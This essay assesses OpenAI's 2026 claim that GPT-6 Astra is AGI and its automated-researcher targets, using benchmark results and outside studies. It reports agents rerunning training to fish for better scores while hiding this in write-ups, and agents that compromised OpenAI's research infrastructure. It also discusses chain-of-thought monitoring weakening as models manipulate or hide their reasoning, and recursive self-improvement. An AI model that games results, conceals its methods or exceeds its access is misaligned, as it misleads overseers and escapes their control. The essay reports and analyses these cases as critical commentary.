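Brockman based his case mainly on computer use. Developers had mostly linked AI to other software by writing a separate connector for each program, and many programs offer no way to build one. An agent that looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard can in principle operate any program a person can. Anthropic had released a trial version of such an agent in 2024, but Brockman thought Astra was the first that was extremely useful. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called the technology "almost this universal connector" and traced the idea to November 2015, before OpenAI had properly started.

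OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was much faster and somewhat more reliable, but it still lost more than a quarter of the available marks.

Brockman also posted that ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzle test that o3 had made famous, was "now saturated." The result depends heavily on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools and manages its memory. Forlini reported that Astra scored 99.9% with an enhanced harness but 66% with the standard one. Franzen pointed out that Nvidia had already reached 100% on the test's public puzzles in August by building a better system around a model. Astra's 66% was still far above the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored.

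ARC Prize said that Astra was meaningful progress toward generalization, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." Walsh said the test covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to something new. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at." Chollet had applied a similar standard to o3.

### The charter's definition and the Remote Labor Index

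None of these tests directly measures whether AI meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name, comes closer. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators compare the two results. The index is the percentage of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

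The best agent in the first round scored 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%. These scores support Marcus more than Altman, at least if a "PhD-level expert" should be able to finish an expert's work.

In November 2026 Anthropic published new figures with the release of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% at a high effort setting. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival, but its own Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21% in the same table.

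Astra fell short of the professional's standard on nearly four projects in five. The index counts ties as successes, while the charter requires AI to outperform people, so Astra's score on these projects could not be higher under the charter's rule. Two months after Brockman's announcement, the best model in the comparison scored below half. On this evidence, Astra did not meet the charter's definition of AGI.

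The index is still only a sample. It leaves out physical work, teamwork and jobs that require talking to a client, which probably makes AI look more capable than it is. It also includes a lot of design and multimedia work, at which language models have been weak, so it may understate their ability at programming or writing. A single score for freelance projects cannot show what share of all paid work AI does better than people.

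It also gives no credit for doing most of a project well. Suppose a project has seven independent steps and a single failure ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time would complete 21% of projects. At 88% it would complete 41%, and at about 91% it would complete more than half. Real projects are less tidy, but the example shows how a model could beat people at most individual tasks and still fail most projects, and how quickly its score could rise with small improvements on each step.

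GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, mostly measures individual tasks, drawn from 44 occupations. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on about 71% of them. By that measure, OpenAI had reached "most" tasks nine months before Astra, although GDPval also counts ties. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) noted that the Astra launch materials did not include a GDPval result. The omission was odd because OpenAI's president was announcing AGI, and GDPval is the company's test closest to the definition of AGI in its charter.

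The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy. Astra can carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, which is an advance over a chatbot. But Mia Glaese, an OpenAI research executive, expected it to work "with humans directing the work at a much higher level." The charter does not specify how much direction a system can need and still count as highly autonomous.

### Looser definitions

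Brockman's claim is easier to defend under OpenAI's other definition, AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans." If this means one model outperforms a typical person across most intellectual tasks, Astra may well qualify. It would not have to complete whole projects to a professional standard or do physical work. Pachocki has also argued that AI need not match every human ability.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected that this definition does not specify which humans, at what tasks, or with what tools. She also objected to the charter's definition, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She concluded that there is no stable definition against which to judge Astra. That conclusion goes too far, because the charter is clear enough for evidence like the Remote Labor Index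 to count against the claim, though her objection to "generally smarter" is harder to answer.

Brockman is also flexible about continual learning, which Altman kept saying was missing. In the Stratechery interview, the host asked whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously, or whether it is enough for an agent to write notes and read them later. Brockman called the mechanism a detail. He cares whether the system behaves like something that can learn and adapt to its user, and he thought written notes had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. His view is reasonable if notes can substitute for continual learning, but a note can record that a client dislikes a certain layout more easily than it can make the agent a better designer. The continual learning Altman had in mind presumably includes the second kind of improvement.

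A looser definition of AGI makes it harder to explain why AGI arrived with Astra in particular. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very capable. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* recounts that Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the field of AGI research, has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark.

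AGI arrived by 2023 or has not arrived yet, depending on the definition. If a company can choose among these definitions after seeing what its model can do, it can also choose the date of arrival. Siegler called the announcement flippant and thought Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it had become. Brockman was open about the ambiguity, and he may sincerely believe that Astra qualifies. But he did not name a test beforehand that Astra could have failed. OpenAI did write its charter beforehand, and Astra's results on the Remote Labor Index did not meet the charter's standard.

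## The targets for an automated AI research intern and researcher

Altman never settled on a definition of AGI, but in October 2025 he proposed a goal to use in its place. On October 28, in the livestream *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), he and Pachocki announced two target dates from OpenAI's internal planning. OpenAI wanted to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a lot of compute, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could carry out larger projects on its own.

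Asked later in the stream when AGI would arrive, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded." He thought it was more useful to define an automated researcher and name a date for it than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. He had a point, since a research manager can judge a researcher's work without a theory of intelligence. But neither he nor Pachocki described a test for the intern or the researcher that day.

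Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman called the goals "plausible" and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." The coverage lost some of this caution. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* treated the dates as targets, while The Information called them a "very specific prediction." Pachocki had encouraged that reading a little by saying the intern was "actually quite close."

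Altman also thought it plausible that AI models would begin to make small discoveries in 2026, and medium or larger ones by 2028. This proved too cautious, as the Navier–Stokes proof, which was more than a small discovery, came less than a year after his forecast.

### Pachocki's technical case

Pachocki measured progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can do. He put the models of October 2025 at about five hours, citing their results at the International Olympiad in Informatics, where they matched the best human contestants. He expected the figure to keep rising quickly through better algorithms, larger training runs, and more test-time compute, where he saw "orders and orders of magnitude to go." Like Brown when o1 launched, he thought important problems justified far more test-time compute, up to entire data centers.

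A programming contest, however, gives the model an exact problem and an automatic score, which research rarely does. In an April 2026 podcast interview, *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki argued that long tasks and hard-to-grade tasks are difficult for the same reason. Even if anyone could recognize success at the end of a year-long project, what to do on the first day is an open-ended question. Models therefore have to learn to judge partial progress, and he was optimistic that RL could teach them to.

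In the same interview he said the researcher would work mostly on its own for longer than the intern and would need less specific instructions. He did not expect anyone to be able to tell a system to "go solve alignment" in 2026. But he thought OpenAI already had the pieces for a system that could work on a particular technical idea, such as a different way to run an evaluation, and mostly needed to put them together.

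### What OpenAI reported in September 2026

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements." OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, task length had grown from five hours to 24 in a little over ten months. At the same rate, it would reach roughly two months of work, a substantial project, by March 2028. The estimate rests on two loosely comparable figures from OpenAI.

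Most of the figures OpenAI published measure how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, the median researcher by agent usage used more than $600 of inference a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. An agent-workday measures only running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug.

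Other figures measure research output more directly. Researchers were contributing code faster, and in August they ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025. One team had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents were answering the questions. OpenAI cautioned that its supply of compute had also grown, which would allow more experiments even without agents. The gap Demirer and colleagues found between code written and software released is a reason to be careful with the coding figure too.

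The closest thing to a test of the intern goal is agents' success rate on tasks researchers gave them, which generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier graded the tasks, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes, which probably favors work that is easy to check. A person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The definition of an intern allows for human direction, so this does not disqualify the system. But OpenAI reported that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, and a task lasting a few days is several times longer than these.

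When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research work, high-level planning made up only a minimal share.

OpenAI conceded that research as a whole would probably speed up by less than these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make half of all research work ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 55 (50 + 5), which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if agents did their half instantly, the project would still take 50 days. To make research five times faster, they would have to speed up about 89% of the work tenfold.

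A more basic objection is that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and decided that it had passed. It published no pass mark beforehand and did not say which measurement it based the decision on. In October 2025 the intern was supposed to accelerate OpenAI's researchers, but the September 2026 definition requires only that it can do certain tasks. OpenAI did discuss acceleration, but its evidence was that the figures fit "the broader impression many of us have internally." The claim is believable under the later definition, but under the earlier one it depends on that impression.

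OpenAI does deserve some credit for publishing figures that weaken its own case, which no rule required. Fortune (2026) called the picture "unusually granular."

### Tests outside OpenAI

Two outside tests required more than an intern's work, because they gave agents a whole research project and no human direction. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarized one of them, run by Epoch AI, that October. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The published method has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

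GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar running times. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but neither agent was open about the practice in its write-up. If people have to check every result for this, they lose some of the time the agents save.

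Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the paper in training, and in a separate run Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text. None of them matched the paper's score. This part of the test bears more directly on the intern claim, because reproducing a published method is a well-defined task that an intern might get. However, these agents had no supervisor to correct them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each agent. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejecting both. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6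 Sol in OpenAI's coding software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgment was poor. They tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers objected to the design of a study, the agents added caveats and carried on. Lack of money didn't hold them back, since they left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. (A heavy user in OpenAI's research organization spends more than twice that sum in a day.) In April, Pachocki had described the next research problem as judging partial progress on a long task, which is close to what the agents lacked.

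This was a small study, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Neither test contradicts OpenAI's claim about the intern, and the unaided engineering in the second somewhat supports it. The failures matter more for the March 2028 goal, which requires a system that can run a project by itself.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's regular work, which is closer to an intern's job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models by the same standards as people on tasks such as planning research projects and graphic design. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee. The standard for an intern might be lower, and graphic design has little to do with training models.

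The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the company and published its findings in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic had probably already crossed its formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

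Agents could double the pace of research and still fail at whole projects. In the made-up example above, they would do so by making about 56% of the work ten times faster, while people kept making the decisions that agents make badly. METR did not investigate OpenAI, but its result makes the impression inside OpenAI easier to believe. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, so the share of work that agents speed up may keep growing.

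### "An Alien Mind" and the pause in training

Pachocki published "An Alien Mind" the day OpenAI announced its intern. In it, he strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does the research that produces better AI. This goes well beyond the "larval" version of RSI that Altman described in 2025. Pachocki reasons that AI has become more intelligent as developers have used more compute, and that automated research is another way to turn compute into intelligence. Willison thought RSI had become OpenAI's "new AGI." The comparison fits in at least one way, because OpenAI refers to "full RSI" without specifying how much of the research AI would have to do.

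Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." OpenAI has mainly checked a reasoning model's intentions by reading its chain of thought. The company tries not to train the model on what it writes there, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

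OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher would help solve alignment. But Fortune reported that many safety experts fear alignment would not keep up with other capabilities. OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to build smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He still wants mandatory safety standards for all labs, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Until those exist, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

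OpenAI may therefore not have built an automated researcher by March 2028, even if the technology allows it. Pachocki is forecasting where AI is heading if development continues on its current path, and he is asking people to consider changing that path. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, either the technology will have fallen short or OpenAI will have held back. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which, because a company that misses a target has an incentive to say it delayed out of caution. As of September 2026, OpenAI was keeping to the date.

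OpenAI had already slowed down once, in response to the Hugging Face incident. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened security and monitoring. Some other research continued throughout.

On August 7, OpenAI further restricted Astra because of early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The restrictions slowed work on Astra. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by about 2%.

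### A proposed limit on capability

On November 30, less than three months after Brockman had welcomed reporters to the AGI era, he and Altman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman had suggested something similar in the October 2025 livestream, when he imagined the world deciding to study RSI together before entering that phase.

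Setting such limits requires a measure of ability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. One advantage of this measure is that pretraining directly lowers it, and better pretraining also lets models do more without written reasoning. OpenAI finds models hard to monitor when they work that way.

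Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting it would push labs toward more RL.

The history of reasoning models supports Kaplan's objection. OpenAI attributed o1's gains to RL and longer thinking, neither of which necessarily makes a model better at predicting ordinary text. Even if OpenAI reached a limit on perplexity, it could keep improving its models in both ways and might still build its automated researcher by March 2028.
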